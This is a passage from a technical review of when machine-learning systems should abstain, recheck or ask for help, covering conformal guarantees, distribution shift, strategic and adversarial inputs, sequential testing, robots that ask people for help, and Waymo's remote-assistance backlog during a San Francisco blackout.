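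*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the promise is also an average over the held-out sets the designer might have drawn. In the example with 99 cases and a 5% target, about 45% of such sets would give a threshold with a true error rate above 5%, and about one in ten would give a rate above 8%. These figures assume enough wrong answers and no ties in confidence. With 999 cases, the true rate would stay below about 6% nine times in ten.

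A designer who wants to be fairly sure about the one calibration set that was drawn has to be stricter. With 999 cases and a 5% target, conformal risk control allows 49 wrong answers. To be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than 5%, the designer could allow only about 38. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is of this stricter kind, which is more useful to someone who will set a threshold once and rely on it for years.

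Both methods also assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the error rate measured on the old scanner's images may be a poor guide to the new error rate.

### Prediction sets and caution

A classifier can also output a prediction set, which is a list of labels that could plausibly be correct. Conformal methods can build these sets so that they contain the true label at least, say, 95% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues ask what kind of agent should want such a set instead of a probability for each label.

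An agent that maximises expected value should prefer calibrated probabilities, and if it has them, its best policy is to act as though they were exactly right. A risk-averse agent, as Kiyani and colleagues define it, wants a level for each decision that the outcome has a 95% chance of reaching or exceeding. This is value at risk applied to actions. If such an agent has only a prediction set, it should find each action's worst outcome across the labels in the set and choose the action whose worst outcome is best.

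In the main experiment, a network classifies chest X-rays. The researchers used AI to help build a table that rates how good each action is for each condition.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In one example, a patient has an 80% chance of being normal, a 15% chance of COVID-19 and a 5% chance of pneumonia. Taking no action has an expected value of 8.0, compared with 4.75 for ordering more tests, so an expected-value agent sends the patient home. A risk-averse agent instead compares each action's worst outcome over the labels in a 95% prediction set, which here are "normal" and "COVID-19". The worst outcome is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for more tests, so this agent orders tests.

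Kiyani and colleagues prove that a well-designed list loses nothing this agent needs, though it seems to contain much less information than a full set of probabilities. The best possible policy gives each patient an action and a floor, and the patient's list contains every condition under which that action would reach the floor. The outcome reaches the floor exactly when the true condition is on the list, so the list contains the true condition at least 95% of the time. An agent that sees only the list can then secure at least the same floor by choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. The right list depends on the table of values, so it isn't always the list of the most probable conditions.

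The researchers compared a method based on this result with an expected-value agent that used calibrated probabilities. The expected-value agent took no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. The risk-averse method, set to a 98% guarantee, took no action for less than 10% of them, and the average value of its decisions was less than 5% lower. In a second test, on film recommendations with a 95% guarantee, the risk-averse method recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and the average value was 15% lower.

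The X-ray result gives some reason to doubt the table's values. When the only doubt is between "normal" and "COVID-19", an expected-value agent using these values takes no action whenever the chance of "normal" exceeds 57%. An agent that orders tests whenever the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 5% behaves as if missing a case were worth −106 instead of 0. If missing a case is that bad, correcting the table is the clearer solution, as with the bets discussed earlier. Prediction sets make more sense when the values are right and the agent still needs a floor on how bad its outcomes can be.

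Like value at risk, the floor doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% of outcomes can be. The method also maximises the average floor over all patients, so outcomes can meet the floor almost always for clear scans and much less often for ambiguous ones. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that an overall guarantee may not be enough in practice. They leave guarantees for particular conditions, such as for patients who have COVID-19, to future work.

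### Guarantees over many decisions

All these guarantees cover one decision at a time, and the risks add up when an agent makes many. The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable risk among the decisions. To keep the chance of any error in 20 decisions to at most 5%, an agent can set a target of 0.25% for each. The 5% limit then holds even if the errors tend to occur together.

The number of held-out cases required grows quickly with the number of decisions. A target of 0.25% requires at least 399 cases, even if the agent gets every one right. For 1,000 decisions, the target would be 0.005% and the minimum would be 19,999 cases.

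Dividing the allowance also works only if each later case still resembles the held-out ones, and an agent's own actions can change which cases it meets. For example, a forager that leaves a berry patch whenever it is unsure will soon be choosing among objects in places the held-out data doesn't cover.

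## Do the rules hold when inputs change or are manipulated?

A threshold chosen on held-out cases, with or without a conformal guarantee, is reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones. When the cases change, the classifier's confidence may not fall.

### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a forager's classifier has learned from objects that average 6 centimetres across, nearly all of them between 4 and 8. The larger ones were usually food, and the classifier has settled on

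log odds of food = 2 × (size − 6)

This gives a 60% probability of food at 6.2 centimetres and 98% at 8. At 50 centimetres the log odds are 88, so the probability is 100% to more than 30 decimal places. The classifier has had no examples of that size, but the formula doesn't account for which sizes it has had examples of. A threshold of 65%, or of 99.9%, would let the forager approach.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, almost always give high confidence on inputs far from their training data. Units in a ReLU network pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the network's output is made up of straight pieces joined at the edges. An input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually stays on one piece,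 where the gap between the class scores usually grows in proportion to the distance. Softmax turns this growing gap into a probability close to 100%. The limited range of pixel brightness reduces the effect for images, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that infinitely many inputs still produce high confidence.

Temperature scaling can't fix this. A temperature of 10 would leave the forager more than 99.9% confident about the 50-centimetre object while cutting its confidence at 8 centimetres, where it has experience, to 60%. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give low confidence far from the training data, and report that this worked surprisingly well without harming accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023)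 adds an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the training data. For example, a score that grows with the square of the distance will eventually overtake any score that grows in proportion to the distance.

### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

Ambiguity rejection would stop the forager at 6.2 centimetres, where the classifier is only 60% confident because the object is close to the boundary between the classes. Novelty rejection would let that object through because its size is ordinary. It would stop the forager at 50 centimetres, which is far from everything in the training data, but ambiguity rejection would not, because that size is also far from the boundary.

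A confidence threshold detects ambiguous inputs, but to detect novel ones, an agent has to model the inputs themselves, regardless of their labels. If the training sizes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the forager could reject anything below about 3.4 or above 8.6 centimetres, though this would also reject 1% of ordinary objects.

Images have too many measurements for such a simple curve. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe several alternatives. Some learn a boundary around the training data, and others measure an input's distance from the nearest typical example. Another trains a network to compress and reconstruct inputs, and treats an input as unfamiliar if the reconstruction is poor.

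An agent can use both tests, but neither detects a change in what familiar inputs mean. If the forager moves to a valley where the 7-centimetre objects are predators, their size is still ordinary and the forager is still 88% confident that they are food.

### When abstaining raises the error rate

This kind of change affects recommendation systems when people's tastes change. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested whether abstention still helps then, using 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens data set. Doku split the ratings in three different ways to test a model that predicted how users would rate films. The model was tested on ratings made later than those it was trained on, on users it had never seen, and on films it had never seen.

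For later ratings, confidence depended on the number of training ratings for the user or the film, whichever had fewer. For new users it depended only on the film's count, and for new films only on the user's. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error in rating points that gives large errors extra weight. The last column bases confidence on the disagreement among five copies of the model, each trained from a different random start, instead of on the counts.

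| Predictions withheld | New users | New films | Later ratings | Later ratings, using disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.067 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.063 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.062 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Abstention helped with new users and, very slightly, with new films. With later ratings, it helped at first and then did harm. The figures imply that the first 10% of predictions withheld had an error of about 1.08, so withholding them helped. The next 15% had an error of only about 0.95, which is lower than the error of the predictions the system kept.

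Doku explains this by distinguishing missing data from missing context. A count of past ratings measures how much data the model has on a user, but not whether the user's tastes have since changed. Doku also proves that raising a threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. A designer can check for such bands on held-out cases, which need to be recent if conditions are changing.

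Withholding a quarter of the predictions raised the error by less than 1%. This small increase was probably not just noise, because withholding predictions at random kept the error between 1.024 and 1.028. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for this failure comes mainly from one data set.

Doku also tried to repair the count-based rule by re-estimating how accurate each confidence level was on each block of 5,000 test ratings, then using the result for the next block. On average, this did slightly worse than leaving the rule alone (1.032 compared with 1.028), but the whole difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier results to use. The two versions were almost identical on the other three blocks, so the test shows that recalibration didn't help, but not that it did harm. A new threshold can't help much if the confidence figures rank the cases wrongly.

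Abstaining based on a better signal, disagreement among models, lowered the error at almost every step. Abstaining based on how recently the user and the film had received ratings also lowered it, but by less. Adding the counts to this recency measure made the results worse than not abstaining.

### Who gets the remaining errors?

Abstention can improve average accuracy while making results worse for some people. Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that it can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and that this is easy to miss without measuring each group separately.

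The problem arises when a classifier relies on a clue that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't cause it. Suppose a program learns to recognise a lung disease partly from the tube doctors use to treat it. It will sometimes be confidently wrong about ill patients who don't have a tube yet. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Error rate on all cases | Confident cases | Error rate on confident cases |
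|---|---|---|---|
| 900 other patients | 10% | 600 | 2% |
| 100 untreated patients | 40% | 40 | 50% |
| Everyone | 13% | 640 | 5% |

Abstaining on the less confident cases cuts the overall error rate from 13% to 5%, but raises it from 40% to 50% for the untreated patients. The program also answers for only 40% of them, compared with 67% of the other patients. Jones and colleagues measured only accuracy and left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work. If the program passes its doubtful cases to a good doctor, the untreated patients might even benefit from the lower coverage, but the doctor never sees the 20 untreated patients whom the program confidently gets wrong.

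The researchers found that abstention can still work well when the classifier is equally accurate for every group before it abstains. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that covers their work, describes accuracy without abstention as a strong indicator of how large the gap between groups will become. The main fix therefore has to come during training, before anyone chooses a threshold. The suggested method, group distributionally robust optimisation, trains the classifier to reduce error in the group where it is highest.

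### Applicants who know the rule

People may also change their inputs deliberately once they know the rule. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models this as a game. A decision maker first announces when it will accept, reject or abstain, and applicants then decide whether to alter their inputs. Doing so changes how qualified they appear without changing their actual qualifications.

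In the main example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and everyone above zero is qualified. The classifier accepts anyone who shows a score of zero or more. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses an amount that grows with the square of the change they make to their score. If the largest change worth making, K, is 1, unqualified applicants between −1 and 0 raise their scores to zero, and the decision maker wrongly accepts 25% of all applicants.

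If the decision maker now abstains on any score between −1 and 1, an applicant must show a score of 1 to be accepted, which is too far for anyone who is unqualified. Unqualified applicants between −1 and 0 stay where they are, and the decision maker abstains on them. The table assumes a loss of 1 for an error and 0.3 for an abstention, and that the decision maker picks the best abstention zone for each K.

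| Largest change worth making (K) | Wrongly accepted, no abstention | Wrongly accepted, with abstention | Average loss, no abstention | Average loss, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Abstention deters manipulation when altering a score is expensive, but has no effect when it is almost free. Between these extremes, the effects can be mixed. When K is 3, half as many unqualified applicants alter their scores, but each has to make a larger change, so the total amount of alteration rises by a quarter.

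Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best abstention rule never leaves the decision maker worse off, since the decision maker could always choose not to abstain. A badly chosen rule can still increase the average loss. If K is 1 and the loss from abstaining is 0.9, an abstention zone from −2 to 2 gives an average loss of 0.675, compared with 0.25 for never abstaining.

The deterrence also harms qualified applicants, which the decision maker's loss doesn't include. When K is 1, qualified applicants with scores between 0 and 1 now have to alter their scores too, and on average they lose a third of what acceptance is worth to them, whereas before they lost nothing.

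The comparison also keeps the classifier's cut-off at zero. If the decision maker could raise it to 1 and never abstain, the same qualified applicants would raise their scores, everyone unqualified would stay below the cut-off, and there would be no errors. In this example, abstention mainly raises the standard for acceptance, so it is most useful to someone who can't change the classifier.

### Several tests in a row

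*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) extends the game to a series of tests that increase in difficulty and reward. Passing moves a person up a level, failing moves them down, and an abstention leaves them where they are. For example, if the classifier gives a person a 90% chance of being qualified, it abstains 36% of the time, promotes them 57.6% of the time and demotes them 6.4% of the time.

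People can now also improve their real ability, but this costs more than faking it, so faking is always the better choice on a single test. Over many tests, improvement has an advantage because most of it lasts. In the main simulation, faking costs 0.75 per unit, improvement costs 0.80, and people keep 90% of their ability from one test to the next. For someone with no ability who wants to show a score of 3, faking costs 2.25 and improving costs 2.40. At the next test, faking costs 2.25 again, while someone who improved still has 2.7 and can get back to 3 at a cost of only 0.24.

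A person who thinks only about the next test would never make a large first effort to improve. If the steps between levels are small, someone who has decided not to cheat will improve, because each small improvement brings a quick reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, a person who only improves can do better in the long run than one who only cheats. The result fails if cheating takes far less effort than improving or if the rewards are very large. In the simulation, the effort required for each differed by only about 6%, so it doesn't show how much easier cheating could be before the result fails.

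Occasional real improvement made the classifier less accurate when people improved less than about 10% of the time and cheated otherwise, because it gave them access to more levels at which to cheat. The proofs cover only people who plan one test ahead, but in a simulation, people who planned further ahead could also choose to improve more than they cheated. Changing how readily the classifiers abstained had only mild effects, so most of the incentive to improve seems to come from the ladder of levels.

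### An adversary who adds unusual inputs

An adversary may want the agent to fail rather than to decide in its favour. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives inputs one at a time. Some come from a fixed natural source, and an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner doesn't know which are which. It answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, even for inserted inputs. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was natural.

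Suppose everything above some unknown size is food and everything below it is a predator. The largest predator seen so far was 4 centimetres and the smallest food item was 7. If a learner must always answer, an adversary can keep causing mistakes by choosing sizes inside the remaining gap. A learner that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake, and each label it sees there narrows the gap.

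It also seldom abstains on natural inputs. After n natural inputs, the next one can fall in the gap only if it is one of the two closest to the boundary among all n + 1. Since the inputs arrive in random order, the chance is at most 2 ÷ (n + 1). Over 1,000 natural inputs, that adds up to at most about 14 abstentions on average.

For more complicated rules, abstaining whenever there is any doubt can mean abstaining almost always. If food could come in several separate ranges of size, an undiscovered range might lie between any two known predators. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner risk a mistake when it would learn a lot from one. The learner calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each possible label. If both labels would leave a lot, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more. A wrong answer then removes at least 40% of the uncertainty, so the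 learner can make only a limited number of these mistakes.

The limits on mistakes and abstentions depend on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. If the learner knows how natural inputs are distributed, it makes on average at most d² × log T mistakes over T inputs and abstains on at most 6d natural inputs. With d = 10 and a million inputs, that is about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, lower these limits to about 480 mistakes and 2 abstentions by tracking all the uncertainty in one measure.

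A learner that doesn't know the natural distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove this with an adversary that divides the sequence into blocks. One block is natural, and the others resemble it so closely that the learner can't tell which is which. What the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next, so it must keep risking either a mistake or an abstention on a natural input. The combined number of mistakes and abstentions on natural inputs must grow at least as fast as the square root of T, even when d is 1.

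Yu and Blanchard (2026) showed in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that learning is still possible for every class of rules with a finite d, provided the adversary chooses its inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions on natural inputs under that condition. With d = 1 and a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, a learner can have about 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions.

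These results depend on there being no penalty for abstaining when the input comes from the adversary. That is reasonable for one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, a processor that guesses the next step of a program to save time, because waiting is no slower than ordinary processing. The assumption doesn't suit a delivery robot, which could stop for every obstacle somebody puts in its way and get a perfect score in this model without delivering anything.

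### False confidence and false doubt

An attacker can target an agent's confidence as well as its labels. If the attack makes a wrong answer look certain, it passes the threshold and the agent acts on it, much as the foragers approached predators that looked like food. If the attack makes right answers look doubtful, the agent abstains when it should act. If an error counts as 5 units of harm and an abstention as 1, causing 100 needless abstentions does as much harm as causing 20 errors.

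False doubt is harder to notice from error counts, because an agent that abstains on cases it would have got right makes no additional errors. False doubt does lower coverage, but so can a harmless change in the inputs. Lowering the threshold to restore coverage is risky before anyone knows the cause, because it also lets through answers the agent was right to withhold.

The harm also depends on the default action for doubtful cases. If they go to a team that can review 50 a day, an attack that sends it 500 delays the cases that need a person. Adding a test for unfamiliar inputs may catch some attacks, but Goel and colleagues warn that methods for detecting adversarial inputs are often brittle. A stricter test also gives attackers another way to make the agent stop.

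## When is it better to check again or ask than to abstain?

Checking again or asking someone else may recover part of what an agent gives up by abstaining. Both take time or other resources, so they are worth doing only if some possible answer would change what the agent does.

### What a second look is worth

The forager from the earlier example gains 1 from a meal and loses 10 to a predator. When it is only 60% sure that an object is food, it stays away and gets 0. It could first take a second look, which gives the right answer 95% of the time whether the object is food or a predator.

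Of 100 such objects, 60 are food and 40 are predators. The look shows "food" for 57 of the 60 food objects and wrongly for 2 of the 40 predators. About 97% of those 59 objects are food, which is above the forager's 91% threshold, so it approaches them. It gains 57 and loses 20, for a net gain of 37, or 0.37 per object. Without the look, it would have avoided all 100 and gained nothing, so looking is worthwhile if the forager loses less than 0.37 per object by doing it.

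If the look is only 80% accurate, it shows "food" for 48 of the 60 food items and 8 of the 40 predators. A "food" result then raises the forager's confidence from 60% to 86%, which is still below the threshold. Approaching all 56 of those objects would gain 48 and lose 80. The look is worth nothing here because the forager should stay away whatever it shows.

For a look with accuracy a, the value is

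0.6 × a − 0.4 × (1 − a) × 10 = 4.6 × a − 4

or zero if that is negative. The look starts to be useful at an accuracy of about 87%, and a perfect one would be worth 0.6.

The value also depends on how sure the forager is beforehand. The figures below are for the 95% look.

| Confidence in food beforehand | Without the look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stays away | 0 |
| 40% | Stays away | 0.08 |
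| 60% | Stays away | 0.37 |
| 91% | Indifferent | 0.82 |
| 95% | Approaches | 0.43 |
| 99% | Approaches | 0.05 |

Looking again is most valuable at the threshold for acting, where the decision is close and a lot is at stake. Szczecina's checking foragers, which lived longest in that simulation, looked again only when neither food nor predator reached 65%. With the payoffs used here, they would miss the most useful looks, which come when the forager is between 65% and 99% sure of food.

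### Looking until the answer is clear enough

Two looks can be worth taking even if one isn't. If the forager takes two 80% looks and approaches only when both show "food", it approaches 38.4 of the 60 food items and 1.6 of the 40 predators on average. That is worth 0.224 per object before subtracting the penalty for looking. An agent that evaluates each look on its own would never take the first. The calculation holds only if errors in the two looks are independent. If fog caused the first mistake, a second look through the same fog may well repeat it.

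Wald's sequential test, introduced in 1945, extends this to any number of looks. The agent adds up the evidence after each look and stops when the total reaches the bound for either conclusion. When each look is 80% accurate, every "food" result multiplies the odds of food by 4 and every "predator" result divides them by 4, so the forager only has to track which result is ahead and by how many. The table shows three ways of setting the bounds for a forager that starts at 60% confidence.

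| Lead needed to approach / to leave | Predators approached | Meals missed | Average number of looks | Net value if a look costs 0.01 | Net value if a look costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 4.8% | 24% | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 / 1 | 1.2% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 4 / 3 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.9 | 0.52 | −0.01 |

Stricter bounds reduce both kinds of error but require more looks. The strictest of the three rules does best when each look uses up little, but it does slightly worse than walking away at once when each look uses up the equivalent of a tenth of a meal.

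If successive observations are independent, no other test reaches the same error rates with fewer observations on average. Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick, in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, give formulas for a version in which evidence arrives continuously. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the agent wants an accuracy of a, their formulas imply that

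average time = noise × (2a − 1) × ln[a ÷ (1 − a)]

With the noise set to 1, reaching 90% accuracy takes 1.8 units of time, 99% takes 4.5 and 99.9% takes 6.9. Doubling the noise doubles each of these times.

How long to deliberate also depends on what else the agent could do with the time. Nguyen and colleagues consider an agent that tries to get as many right answers per hour as possible and must wait a fixed period between decisions. If the wait is 100 units, the agent should aim for about 99% accuracy, because it gets few chances to answer. If the wait is 10 units, 90% is enough. With no wait, the agent should guess immediately, because a wrong answer wastes only time. Guessing immediately would be a terrible policy for an animal that could die from a wrong answer.

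Evidence can also carry over from one decision to the next if the right answer tends to stay the same. In a limited series of such decisions, the agent should deliberate longer over the early ones, because what it learns from them will help with the later ones.

### A fast system and a slow one

An animal that hears a twig snap may be killed before it can look several times. Mammals appear to have two routes for detecting threats, a quick one that gives coarse information and a slower one through the cortex that gives more detail. In *Mammalian choices*, Trimmer, Houston and colleagues (2008) modelled how an animal should use the two.

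The fast system receives one signal and decides immediately whether to flee. The slow system adds up evidence as in Wald's test but has only one bound. The animal flees if the evidence for a predator reaches that bound, and otherwise keeps feeding and watching. If a predator is there, the animal's chance of survival falls exponentially with the time before it flees.

The table comes from solving the model with the settings the researchers used for their charts. Feeding in safety is worth 10, fleeing is worth −1, and each system uses the best threshold for the level of danger.

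| Chance that a predator is there | Fast system: killed if it is | Fast system: flees if it isn't | Slow system: killed if it is | Slow system: flees if it isn't | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 1% | 17% | 0.2% | Slow |
| 10% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 3% | Almost equal |
| 50% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 26% | Fast |

When predators are rare, the slow system does better on both counts, because the fast one would need a very strong signal to justify fleeing. Delay is riskier when predators are common, because one is likely to be nearby. If the chance that a predator is present is above about 79%, the slow system's best policy is to flee without gathering any evidence. Which system does better also depends on how sharp each one's senses are and how quickly the predator strikes.

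An animal with both systems can do better than with either alone, but each system must be adjusted for the other. Suppose the chance of a predator is 50% before the twig snaps, and the fast system, using its best threshold from the table, doesn't make the animal flee. That lowers the chance to about 1.6%, because the fast system catches nearly every predator at that threshold. If the slow system still starts from 50%, it will make the animal flee far too readily. The fast system should have a higher threshold for fleeing than if it worked alone, so that it leaves some doubtful cases to the slow one.

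Giving the slow system the original signal, instead of only the fact that the animal hadn't fled, improved the results very little. Trimmer and colleagues argue that the signal adds much only when it separates danger from safety well, and in that case the fast system needs little help. They caution that this might not hold if signals varied more in one situation than in the other.

The model is consistent with a brain-imaging study the researchers cite, in which activity moved from the front of the cortex to an older part of the brain as a threat grew, but that study didn't test the model directly. The researchers suggest measuring reaction times, because the different ways of combining the systems lead to similar payoffs but quite different speeds.

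### Robots that ask

Looking again can't help when only another person knows the missing information. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, no camera can show which one the person meant.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule called KnowNo for such cases. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction, which builds lists that contain the right label with a chosen frequency, uses 400 labelled examples to set a cut-off. The robot acts if only one option is above the cut-off and asks a person to choose if there are several. With a cut-off of 20%, for instance, it would ask if the plastic bowl had 50% and the metal bowl 30%, but would act if they had 85% and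 10%.

If the person always answers correctly, the plan can fail only when the right option is missing from the list, so a list that contains the right option 85% of the time gives the right plan at least 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in the task. The guarantee then covers the whole task, so the designer doesn't have to divide the permitted risk among the steps.

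They tested the rule on real robots, one sorting toy food to suit a person's tastes and the other doing chores in an office kitchen.

| Task | Rule | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | Never ask | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never ask | None | 62% | 51% | Never |
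| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |

KnowNo met its targets for planning, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in carrying out a plan. The sorting robot also finished only 8% of its trials without human help. A simpler rule, which added options to the list until their probabilities reached a set total, had the same planning success but required help even more often (on 72% of steps when sorting and in 81% of trials in the kitchen).

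When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were biased towards some answer letters, planning success stayed at 87% but the rate of asking rose to 86%. With a weaker model, people using such a system therefore have to answer more questions to get the same success rate.

KnowNo also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. The robot asks for help whenever two options are plausible, whether the wrong one would start a fire in the microwave or only put a block on the wrong side of a bowl. By the reasoning used for the forager, asking about the block might not be worth a person's time.

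### Unclear instructions and missing skills

Later work tries to make models ask less often, or ask for the right kind of help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model so that its lists more often contain a single option, and reports substantially fewer requests for help than with other retraining methods. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that distinguishes ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks, and work on web-browsing agents that combines uncertainty about single steps with uncertainty about the whole sequence.

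*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict what each would do. A model that handles images and text describes the predicted outcomes and compares them with the instruction. The options always include "none of the above", and a conformal cut-off again determines which stay on the list.

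- If one movement is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to guide the arm, because none of its movements would do the job.

In one example, a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that only picks the best match will be confident, since most people are right-handed. The researchers therefore have the model list what the person could have meant before it scores the movements. That list includes the possibility that the person is left-handed, in which case none of the movements is suitable.

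Answering a question takes a person much less effort than guiding a robot arm. Yuan and colleagues measured the share of the robot's steps that needed a person, counting each question as one step of human control.

| Task | Their method | A person watches and steps in | Robot asks when copies of its controller disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
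| Fitting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement among copies led to the most interventions in all three tasks. The copies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every grasp would work, so their disagreement is a poor reason to call for help. The evidence is limited because each evaluation used only 40 trials, and the advantage would be smaller if a question counted as several steps.

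### Which cases to hand over

Doubt alone is a poor reason to hand over a case, as the radiologist's clear and blurred scans showed. Methods known as learning to defer use past cases to predict where the helper will do better than the model. If an error costs E and asking costs k, the agent should hand over a case when

(helper's chance of being right − model's chance of being right) × E > k

The difference matters most when the helper has little time. In the invented example below, a program reads 400 scans, 100 of each type, and a doctor has time for only 100 of them.

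| Type of scan | Program is right | Doctor is right | Errors avoided by handing over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 97% | 2 |
| Blurred | 55% | 58% | 3 |
| Makes sense only with the patient's history | 75% | 95% | 20 |
| Contains a very faint pattern | 70% | 60% | −10 |

A confidence threshold would send the doctor the blurred scans, because the program's confidence is lowest on those, and would avoid three errors. Sending the scans that need the patient's history would avoid 20 errors. The program should classify the scans with faint patterns itself, even if the doctor has time to read them.

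To learn such a rule, a designer needs records of how both the helper and the model performed, including on cases the model would normally handle alone. The records also have to reflect real working conditions, since a doctor who reads 100 scans in a day may be less accurate than one who reads 20.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it matters which cases a robot asks about. The researchers trained a predictor to estimate how far a robot's next movement would be from an expert's, and had the robot ask for the expert's movement whenever the estimate was high. The figures are averages over four sets of simulated tasks for one of the three robot models tested.

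| When the robot asks | Share of decisions on which it asks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| When its own action probabilities are spread out | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| When it is likely to differ from the expert | 49.0% | 72.0% |

Well-chosen questions raised the completion rate by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the same number of random questions. Using the predictor to decide when to ask also worked slightly better than using the robot's own uncertainty, and it led to fewer questions. The test of learning to defer is incomplete, because a robot can differ from an expert and still succeed. The expert was also another trained program, so it was always available and never got tired. On the longest tasks, the robot asked for help on 66% of its decisions but completed only 43% of the tasks.

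Asking for help also affects the robot's later decisions. If the expert moves the arm, the next decision starts from a different position, so a designer can't find the best threshold from a fixed record of old cases. Liu and colleagues ran whole tasks at every threshold they considered and kept only the thresholds that passed a statistical test for the target failure rate.

### When every agent asks at once

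A single robot with its own expert never has to queue for help, but agents that share experts might. Suppose 1,000 agents share a team, and each needs help 1% of the time. If their doubts are unrelated, about ten need help at any moment, and a team of 25 people will almost always be enough. If they all become unsure for the same reason, they may need no help 99% of the time and then 1,000 people at once. The average is the same in both cases, so a designer can't tell from average coverage which one to expect.

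Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a problem like this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

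Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that the first lights failed at around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these stops were due to heavy traffic or other drivers rather than dark traffic lights. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves.

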